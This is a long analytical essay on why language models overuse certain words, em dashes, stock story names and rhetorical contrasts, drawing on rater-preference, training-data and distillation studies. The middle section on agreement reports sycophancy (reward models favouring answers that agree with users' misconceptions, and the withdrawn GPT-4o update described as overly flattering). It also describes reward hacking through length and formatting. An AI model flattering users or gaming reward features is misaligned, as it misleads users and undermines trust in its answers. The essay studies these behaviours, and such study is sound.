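The second study avoids both problems. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and instruction-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the trained one, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

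To imitate the feedback procedure, Juzek and Ward had the trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded any version with "delve" or another of the notorious words, and kept only those of 90 to 110 words. They scored each version by how many of the trained model's favoured words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had increased more. They then chose 30 pairs in which one version scored far higher than the other. Companies often recruit raters in the Global South, so the 400 participants came from countries there where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After Juzek and Ward removed careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the words.

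They call this result highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each participant supplied up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but the significance they report for it is for a test of whether the preference differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above 50%. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

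The results for "nuanced" also fit the theory poorly. Participants chose the higher-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced", like "delve", had begun to stand out as AI writing. They may be right, but they had not planned this comparison. Under the theory, participants should have had an especially strong preference for "nuanced", because it was the word that had increased most in the trained model.

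The measured preference also looks too small to explain the increase. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, which, with β at 0.1, would require raters to favour it about 58% of the time. In the experiment, raters preferred text with a whole set of favoured words only 52.4% of the time. A lower β, repeated rounds of training, or raters who liked such words more before they became notorious could explain the gap. SFT may also have caused part of the increase, since the trained Llama had been through that too.

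### Familiar, long and neatly formatted answers

Raters may also favour a certain kind of text without noticing any particular word. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar and predictable text. It cites psychological research on processing fluency, the feeling that a text is easy to read, which can make the text seem truer or better.

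They tested this on HelpSteer, a public collection of answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used a base model's probability for each answer as a measure of how typical it was. Their model of the reward is:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

The first term is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives:

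π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

If two jokes are equally good and the starting model tells them 70% and 30% of the time, a γ of 2 changes these shares to 84% and 16%, and a γ of 5 to 99% and 1%. This is mode collapse, which has the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature, except that training has made it permanent. In the opening illustration of *Verbalized Sampling*, a chatbot answers five separate requests for a coffee joke with the same one, about a coffee that "got mugged".

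The direction of this bias is better established than its size. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable, so part of α could reflect a justified preference for clarity. The estimates of α also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't go directly into the formula. The narrowing also doesn't always happen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should match, and that fine-tuning can move them in either direction.

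Typicality bias is a good explanation for stock openings and repeated jokes, but a less convincing one for "delves". That word appeared about once in every five million words of the 2020 abstracts, so a preference for familiar text should work against it, unless it was more common in other kinds of writing that raters had read or the base model was trained on.

Replacing the raters with an LLM judge may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges that favour answers from their own model family. On average, the judges gave tokens in those answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family preference by 61%, but it is unresolved whether predictability causes the preference. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes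 how much the model favours predictable writing when judging. This is some evidence against a runaway process in which each generation of judges favours predictable prose more than the last.

LLM judges also rate longer answers higher, so researchers developed scoring methods that correct for length. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* why training amplifies such features. A reward model has to compress many qualities into one number, and it tends to rely on features that are easy to detect and often accompany good answers, such as length, politeness and neat formatting. Adding these is easier than improving the reasoning. If careful answers in the preference data tend to be long, for instance, the reward model may give a high score to an answer that is merely long. A closing summary, an offer of further help and a contrast with a view that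 nobody holds all add length and can make an answer look thorough. Juzek and Ward cite research finding that even subtle preferences for features such as boldface or emoji in the training judgements can substantially change a model's behaviour.

### Agreement and enthusiasm

Stock enthusiasm may similarly come from a preference for answers that agree with the user. Early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference judgements, and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using only these labels predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability of winning by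 more than about six percentage points, roughly the preference in the worked example above. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also helped an answer to win.

They then looked at the reward model used to train Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic chatbot. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. The plain corrections contained no explanation, so a bias toward fuller answers may account for some of this. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

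Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward, some forms of sycophancy decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

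In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta published *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a larger analysis that separates warranted agreement from sycophancy. They compared how much the preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators in five countries.

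Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, but when ties are excluded, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. By the formula above, with β at 0.1, a 59% win rate would raise a habit from 1% of answers to about 28%. The stronger objection to the view is that the preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user had stated a fact correctly. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so raters do not prefer flattery everywhere. Even so, a reward model trained mostly on examples where the user is right may also reward agreement when the user is wrong.

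The preference can also come from a language model instead of people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with an LLM judge whose written instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

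Most of this evidence concerns agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and false agreement are largely separate inside a model, so a preference for agreement explains "You're absolutely right!" more directly than "Great question!"

The best-known case from a commercial product involved both raters and reward models. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and said that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal,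 which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the automated evaluations looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. This fits the view well, since people approved of the model's manner in a small trial and OpenAI had to withdraw it within days of the general release. It also suggests that ordinary users' ratings can push a model in the same direction as paid annotators' ratings. But this was not a controlled test. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it did not say in either statement what happened when the thumbs-up reward was the only change.

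### Whether "delve" came from annotators in Africa

In April 2024 the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern proposed a more specific version of the theory. As the programmer Simon Willison (2024) summarises it, AI companies often outsource annotation to countries such as Nigeria, where many people speak excellent English and wages are low. Formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary, so annotators there might have favoured answers containing "delve" because the word seemed normal to them. Others have extended the idea to Kenya.

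The outsourcing is well documented. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, describes thousands of young Kenyans who label images and filter toxic content for online platforms, and reports similar work in Nigeria, Uganda and Ghana. Juzek and Ward cite a *Time* investigation of Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid less than $2 an hour to help make ChatGPT less toxic. But labelling toxic text is a different job from choosing the better of two essays. Little is publicly known about who made the preference judgements for ChatGPT, so it is conjecture that Nigerians or Kenyans made enough of them to influence the model, and that they favoured "delve".

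Juzek and Ward checked the linguistic part of the theory in the International Corpus of English, which samples many national varieties. They found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any variety. This is weak evidence against the theory, because most of the samples contain only about a million words. "Delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words in the 2020 abstracts. If it is about as rare in general English, a variety in which it was five times as common would still have only about three examples per sample.

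Juzek and Ward's experiments with raters don't settle the question either. The participants who disliked "delve" were in India. Most participants in the second study were in Africa, but the researchers had removed "delve" from the abstracts and had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to raters in Lagos, Nairobi, London and Chicago.

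Juzek and Ward also suggest explanations that don't involve dialect. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the raters may have shared their generation's taste. Or raters skimming unfamiliar text under time pressure may take certain words as a sign of quality, in which case raters in any country might favour the same words.

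## The view that training text creates the habits

Another explanation is that the habits come from the text the model learned from rather than from raters. The strongest version of this view is that later training can only amplify patterns already in that text, and that the text contains every familiar tic somewhere. Boggia, for example, suggests that corrective contrasts come partly from copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages, where emphatic corrections are associated with high reader engagement. Boggia calls this plausible but has not measured it.

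In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of amplification by training small models from scratch, so that they knew all the training text. It included worked solutions to maths problems in several formats, some in code and some in ordinary prose. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models only for correct final answers. In run after run, the model soon wrote nearly all its answers in a single format. In one run, 62% of the answers were at first in one style of code and 28% in another, and the 28% style took over. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first style in the training text, that style took over instead, although its answers had been less accurate at the start. So rewarding only correct answers can still produce a uniform style, and the training text helps to determine which one.

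*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) qualifies the premise. It reports that reinforcement learning can build strategies that the base model never used as a whole, provided that base training has supplied simpler procedures to build them from. The equivalent for wording is that a model can build a phrase from familiar words. Almost any English phrase can be built that way, so the premise can't explain why a model overuses "delve" and not "burrow". Supporting the view also requires evidence that the training text made these particular habits likely.

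Mustafa Ocal, a computer scientist at Florida International University, attributes these habits to the training text. He told Drucker (2026, *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*) that developers give the most weight to great authors and journalists, who use em dashes constantly, and that "delve into" is also common in high-quality sources. But a model that only copied its best sources would use em dashes and "delve" about as often as those sources do. Juzek and Ward's comparison showed that ChatGPT used "delve" and similar words far more often.

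In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke suggests that the dashes come from old printed books. GPT-4o used about ten times as many em dashes as GPT-3.5, and AI companies began scanning printed books in the period between the two models. Goedecke suggests that many of these books were old. In one historical count, dashes peaked around 1860 at about 3.5 per thousand words, compared with 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades. That difference is too small to explain the models' dash use. A model that matched the 1860 average would use at most 40% more dashes than a modern writer, and GPT-4.1 has used about three times the 1860 rate. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation and wonders why AI prose doesn't otherwise resemble *Moby-Dick*.

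### The Markdown account of the em dash

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, proposes a different source. Markdown is a simple code for formatting plain text, in which a # marks a heading, a hyphen starts a list item and three hyphens draw a line across the page. Freeburg's account has five steps:

1. Much of the well-organised text on the web, such as software documentation and answers on Stack Overflow, is in Markdown, and developers who select for quality end up with a lot of it.
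2. From this text, models learn to divide their answers into marked sections. The dashes in Markdown usually mark a boundary.
3. The em dash is not a Markdown symbol, but it is the one kind of dash that is also ordinary punctuation. A model that has to write plain prose drops its headings and bullet points and can still mark boundaries with em dashes.
4. Later training strengthens or weakens the habit, depending on what raters and developers prefer.
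5. The two explanations are complementary. Training text explains why the em dash was available, and later training explains how often it appears.

To test this, Freeburg asked twelve models for thousand-word essays on ten everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to write flowing prose without Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only three topics. The figures are em dashes per thousand words.

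| Model | No restriction | No Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

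Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per thousand words, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. The instruction removed almost all headings, bullet points and bold type from every model's essays. In a further test, Freeburg also told four models not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then used none, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per thousand words and DeepSeek V3 used 1.57.

GPT-4.1 still used most of its em dashes when it stopped using Markdown, as the third step predicts. But the first instruction didn't mention em dashes, so almost any theory would predict that many would remain. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is more informative because an instruction about formatting removed 98% of its em dashes. This is some evidence that the model's em dashes are linked to formatting, although the request for "flowing prose" may have changed its style more generally. But it doesn't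 fit the third step, which implies that the dashes should have remained. Freeburg attributes such differences to later training and acknowledges that this makes the account hard to falsify, because a high rate can be explained as amplification and a low rate as suppression.

The most direct evidence that training text creates the tendency comes from Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used 0.49 em dashes per thousand words, and the instruction-trained version used none. But the base model's rate reflects only four dashes in 8,186 words and is less than a sixth of the human average. Any model trained on human prose would produce an occasional em dash, with or without Markdown. Freeburg has no base model from a family whose later training increases the rate, so the amplification in the fourth step is an inference.

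Evidence on the second step is mixed. Freeburg's base Llama used more Markdown than the trained version, with 28 headings, bullets and similar features across ten essays, compared with five. But in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) stripped everything except the formatting from texts by four base models. A classifier could then identify which model wrote a text only 38.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. For the instruction-trained versions, it was right 77.7% of the time. Sun and colleagues think this is because base models tend to write plain text. Their base models were continuing web pages, though, while Freeburg's were writing essays.

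Freeburg concludes that training data creates the tendency and later training determines how strong it is. The second claim has better support, because the large companies use much of the same web text, yet their models range from no em dashes to more than ten per thousand words.

### Elias in the lighthouse

For a different habit, researchers have been able to search the training text itself. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small Olmo model. They gave each model five bare prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", a thousand times each. They used another model to extract character names, settings and occupations, and a statistical procedure to pick out the most common.

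The result was eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Gemini strongly preferred the name Elias, GPT preferred Mara and Olmo preferred Elara, while Claude hardly used any of the three. But every model used the word "lighthouse" more than 1,300 times per million words, compared with 5.5 times per million in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021.

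Olmo is the only one of the four whose training text is public, so it allows the fairest comparison between what a model saw and what it wrote. These are uses per million words:

| Word | Novels | Web fiction in base training | Stories in later training | Olmo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
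| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| librarian | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.5 | 304 |

Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the data for Olmo 3's later training, and only 3,053 of them contained any of the eleven words. A model that copied what was common would use one of the words in about 4 stories out of 100, but the four models together did so in 88. It would also write a lot of fan fiction about video games, cartoons and Japanese media, which are among the main topics of the training stories. So the models can't simply be copying whatever is common in their training text when they write these stories.

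A weaker version of the view is still tenable, in which the text supplies the candidates and something else selects among them. "Elara" was about 90 times as common in the stories used for later training as in web fiction, so Olmo had many chances to learn the name. The selection could also have been weak. If the model began by using the eleven words in 4% of its stories, as in the training data, raters or a judge who preferred such stories about 63% of the time would be enough to raise the share to 88%. This estimate uses the formula for preference training given earlier, with β at 0.1.

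The distribution of the words across the training stages fits this explanation. One or more of them appeared in 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. But where the data contained pairs of answers, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen one. If the rejected stories had just as many lighthouses, DPO would not have tended to favour lighthouses. Comparing the chosen and rejected stories, as Peng and colleagues did for the Mandarin contrast, would help settle this.

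Copying may also play a larger part than it appears to from the totals, because a model learns which answers go with which prompts. A story about a cartoon character was probably a response to a request for one, so it teaches the model little about how to answer a bare "Write a story". If only a few hundred training stories answered prompts like that, and most of them were set in lighthouses, Olmo could be copying them closely. Hamilton and Mimno don't break down their counts by prompt. They guess that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both frequent in the training stories, and towards the safest examples, but they leave that for future work.

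### Habits inherited from other models

The name "Elara" is almost unknown in novels, so its appearances in Olmo's training stories probably came from other models. Several of the stories' sources have "r1" or "qwq" in their labels, apparently after the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ.

Sun and colleagues showed in two experiments that supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers passes on that model's habits. In the first, they trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. As a result, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' answers apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, when guessing would give 50%. In the second, they trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another copy on Gemma's. The classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

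Inherited habits can also survive further training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, replaced each word in a model's answers with its part of speech, so that "Let me compute" became verb, pronoun, verb. They counted sequences of three to five parts of speech and compared each model's sequences with those of ten possible teachers. They tested twelve public models whose predecessors had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Ten of the twelve had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any more of R1's answers. The method correctly identified R1 as the teacher for all twelve.

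The later training did not consistently strengthen R1's patterns. Seven of the twelve models resembled R1 more closely than their predecessors did on one set of maths problems, but only three did on another. SFT on model-written answers can therefore give a model a habit without raters. Further SFT on different text can also hide the original source, so a model may have had a teacher even if it shows no trace of one.

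Style may pass between models more easily than knowledge does. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned to sound as fluent and confident as it does, but were less accurate about facts. In experiments discussed in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote only sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. If tics could spread this way, deleting every "Elara" from the training data would not stop them. As the title indicates, however, the effect may depend on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.

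Inheritance may also explain why models from different companies share habits such as overusing "flickered". *Antislop* (2025) compares 67 models with human writing and finds that the word is among the 120 most overused for 98.5% of the models. But inheritance can't explain how the first model with a habit acquired it.

*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examines a habit that is easier to trace, the names that models give to invented experts. Brzozowski and others had earlier studied models fine-tuned on text that Claude Sonnet wrote about five unrelated subjects, and had found a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in all five. Later versions of Claude more often used "Elena Vasquez", who appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 30 requests for a fictional expert, but only 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. By then the name had spread beyond the chatbot. On Zenodo, a research repository run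 by CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records that cited nonexistent journals and had false publication dates. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports large numbers of stories about Elias Thorne in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites.

Text like this can end up in the training data for later models even if no developer deliberately uses another model's answers. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of the pages in Common Crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. Their estimate allows for AI text that detectors miss and human text that they flag by mistake. They conclude that earlier models increasingly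 shape the style of newer ones. However, they did not train any models on these pages, so the size of this effect is unknown. It may be smaller than the 24% suggests, because developers often give Wikipedia extra weight, and the share was only 11.6% on the web's most central sites, which include Wikipedia's.

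## What traced cases show about the origin

If the habits come from training text, a model should have them before preference training begins. If they come from raters and reward models, they should appear or grow sharply during preference training, and the evaluators should favour the wording itself, not just good answers that happen to contain it. Either explanation must also account for how a habit encouraged in one setting spreads to others. Researchers have traced a few habits closely enough to test these points.

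### Base models and their tuned versions

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the output with the human author's next 500 words. They started with 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs and television scripts, and kept the 8,290 for which every model produced usable text. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and two sizes of Llama 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

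Researchers counted 66 features of vocabulary, grammar and rhetoric from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "she crossed the room, glancing at the clock", 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. The instruction-tuned Llamas showed the same pattern in a milder form, while the base Llamas stayed close to the human rates.

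The vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The larger instruction-tuned Llama used "palpable" 47 times as often as people did. The base models' most overused words look more like accidents. The smaller base model's most overused word was "Deborah", largely because one text repeated the name 308 times. Many of the words GPT-4o overused would be unremarkable in a novel, but it also used them in other genres, where they stand out.

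Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning introduced these preferences, since differences in base training can't explain a gap between two versions of the same Llama model. This is good evidence against the idea that the habits come straight from ordinary human writing. But "instruction tuning" here covers both SFT on example answers and preference training, so Llama could have picked up "palpable" from the examples without any rater preferring it. The set-up also favors the base models, because a model that just continues its prompt will tend to sound human after 500 words of human prose, but might sound different after the opening of a sales page.

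Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, found that some habits do start in the base model. They had the base and tuned versions of six open models continue the first halves of 42,000 biomedical abstracts from before ChatGPT. For each word, they recorded the share of 50-word windows in which it appeared, for people (H), base models (B) and tuned models (T). They then calculated how much of a tuned model's overuse arose after base training:

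shift = min(T − H, T − B) − max(0, B − H)

Suppose a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of base-model windows and 20% of tuned-model windows. The tuned model's rate is 8 points above the base model's, and the base model's is 2 points above the human rate, so the shift is 8 minus 2, or 6 points.

The share of windows containing "furthermore" was 7.7 percentage points higher for the tuned models than for people. The average shift from base to tuned models was 7.5 points, so nearly all of the overuse arose after base training. For "suggest", the base models exceeded people by 9.6 points and the tuned models by 9.3, so later training added nothing on average. In other cases, one stock word seems to have replaced another. The base models overused "result" and "also", while the tuned models overused "finding" and "additionally".

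Some of the base models' overuse may come from how the researchers generated the text. They set the temperature to zero, so the models always took the most likely next token, which can make a model with a mild preference for an opening such as "These results suggest that" use it consistently. Temperature made a large difference in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), where GPT-3.5 Turbo, used to continue text, matched human style very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at zero. The best match overall was a base model, Llama 3.1.

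Juzek and colleagues call their measure a preference shift, but their tuned models had also been through supervised fine-tuning. To separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of preference training, researchers need models whose developers released a version after each stage.

### The Mandarin contrast and its evaluators

Peng and colleagues used such models in their study of the Mandarin "not X, but Y" and also tested whether evaluators favour the construction itself. Their classification of uses, outlined earlier, rests on a series of yes-or-no tests. Under the first three, a contrast is defective if it conflicts with the facts, attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it, or disrupts the meaning of the passage. For example, the invented sentence "A whale is not a mammal, but a sea creature" is defective because whales are mammals.

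A use with no defect is optional, meaning correct but unneeded, if it fails any of three tests. The sentence must actually reject one thing and replace it with another, the context must give a reason for the rejection, and the rejection must add something. One answer in the study, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup victory, fails the second test. It explained that he was champion not because he finally won, but because more than twenty years of effort had brought him redemption, though nobody had reduced the title to winning. A closing line such as "the problem is not water, but space" fails the third test if the reply has already explained that a basil plant is drooping from cramped roots and not from thirst.

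A use that passes every test is substantive. In another answer, a victory speech for a swimmer with a long history of injury, the swimmer thinks "not the moment I touched the wall" but of the mornings of the past few years. Listeners would expect a new champion to remember the finish, and the history of injury gives this swimmer a reason to think of those mornings instead.

Peng and colleagues gave five commercial models 1,061 Chinese prompts and collected 5,285 usable answers. The models used the construction 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters. The rate in human answers, essays and dialogues was 0.94, so the models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often. The people were answering different prompts, and the human rate is based on only 38 occurrences. However, chance alone is unlikely to explain even the smallest gap, and the search for human examples accepted more variants of the construction,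 which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

The table shows how they classified 307 of the models' uses and 33 of the human ones.

| Label | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Optional: unlicensed | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| Optional: redundant | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Optional: no real contrast | 0.7% | 0% |
| Defective | 1.3% | 3.0% |

In total, 52.8% of the models' uses were optional, versus 33.3% of the human ones. With 33 human examples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in thirty. The labels are also uncertain. Two people with a background in linguistics labelled the same 100 cases and agreed on 77, while random labelling in the overall proportions would give agreement on about half. A language model labelled the human examples, and nobody reviewed those labels. The higher density in the models is therefore better established than their larger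 share of optional uses.

Redundant contrasts typically came 86% of the way through an answer, compared with 34% for substantive ones. A third of the redundant contrasts followed a summarising phrase. Many of them are thus closing flourishes, which may be why they are so noticeable.

To test the evaluators, Peng and colleagues edited each answer in two ways. One version reversed the order, giving "Y, not X", and the other kept only Y. Five public reward models then scored the original and edited answers. When the answer did not need the contrast, three models scored the original order higher than the reversed one in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth favored the original only weakly, and the fifth favored the reversed order.

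An edit can make a sentence clumsier, and a reward model might reasonably score it lower for that. So Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with only pairs that another language model had rated equal on every applicable aspect of general quality. The same three reward models still scored the original order higher 73% to 78% of the time. This makes clumsiness a less likely explanation, though a general rating could miss a slight awkwardness in one sentence. The percentages also measure only how often the original scored higher, while the effect on training depends on how much higher.

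Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared each original with its edited versions on a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a strong preference for the original. When the edit deleted an unlicensed contrast, Claude's average was 0.630 and GPT's was 0.519. A judge that responded to context should prefer the original more strongly when the contrast is needed, because deleting it then removes useful information. But Claude's average for substantive contrasts was 0.632, and GPT's preference also hardly changed. One judge wrote that the Messi sentence was "slightly odd logically" but read "smoothly and passionately".

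Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also produced the initial labels for the models' uses. So it could identify unneeded contrasts when it worked through the tests one by one, and still prefer answers that contained them when choosing the better answer. If that holds for other judges, telling a judge to check for unneeded contrasts might help more than replacing it with a stronger model.

The rise in frequency through SFT and DPO, described earlier, is weaker evidence. In the two families with a version after each stage, DPO added more than SFT did. For Tülu 3, which builds on Llama 3.1, the frequency rose by 0.02 per 10,000 characters at SFT and 0.15 at DPO. For OLMo 2, it rose by 0.08 and 0.12. Some of these increases are fragile. Leaving out answers cut off at the length limit turns the SFT increase for OLMo 2 into a decrease. Ten of the twelve open models also used the construction at about half the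 human rate or less, so most of them don't have the tic the study was meant to explain.

The preference data has a similar problem. In OLMo 2's data, 253 chosen answers and 200 rejected ones contained the construction, out of about 377,000 pairs. For Tülu 3 the counts were 86 and 75, a gap that could easily be chance. After Peng and colleagues adjusted for answer length and the proportion of Chinese text, neither dataset showed a clear preference for the construction. The chosen answers may have contained more contrasts because they were longer.

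Peng and colleagues warn that these training comparisons are only observational, but the study does show that some evaluators favour the construction whether or not it is needed. We don't know whether such evaluators caused the habit in the five commercial models, because the companies don't publish their reward models.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a habit that the company traced using its own rewards and training data. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming at the time.

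With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common. OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's standing instructions included "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language", which could account for some of the goblins. But mentions had been growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

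OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This doesn't quite show that the word itself raised the score, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by editing one phrase and leaving the rest of the answer alone. Even if the goblins were only a by-product of playfulness, training would still have made them more common.

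The most important finding for the origin of tics in general is that goblins also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, even though training applied the Nerdy reward only when those instructions were present. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the rate with the instructions rose from 2% to 10%, for example, the rate without them might have risen from 0.02% to 0.1%.

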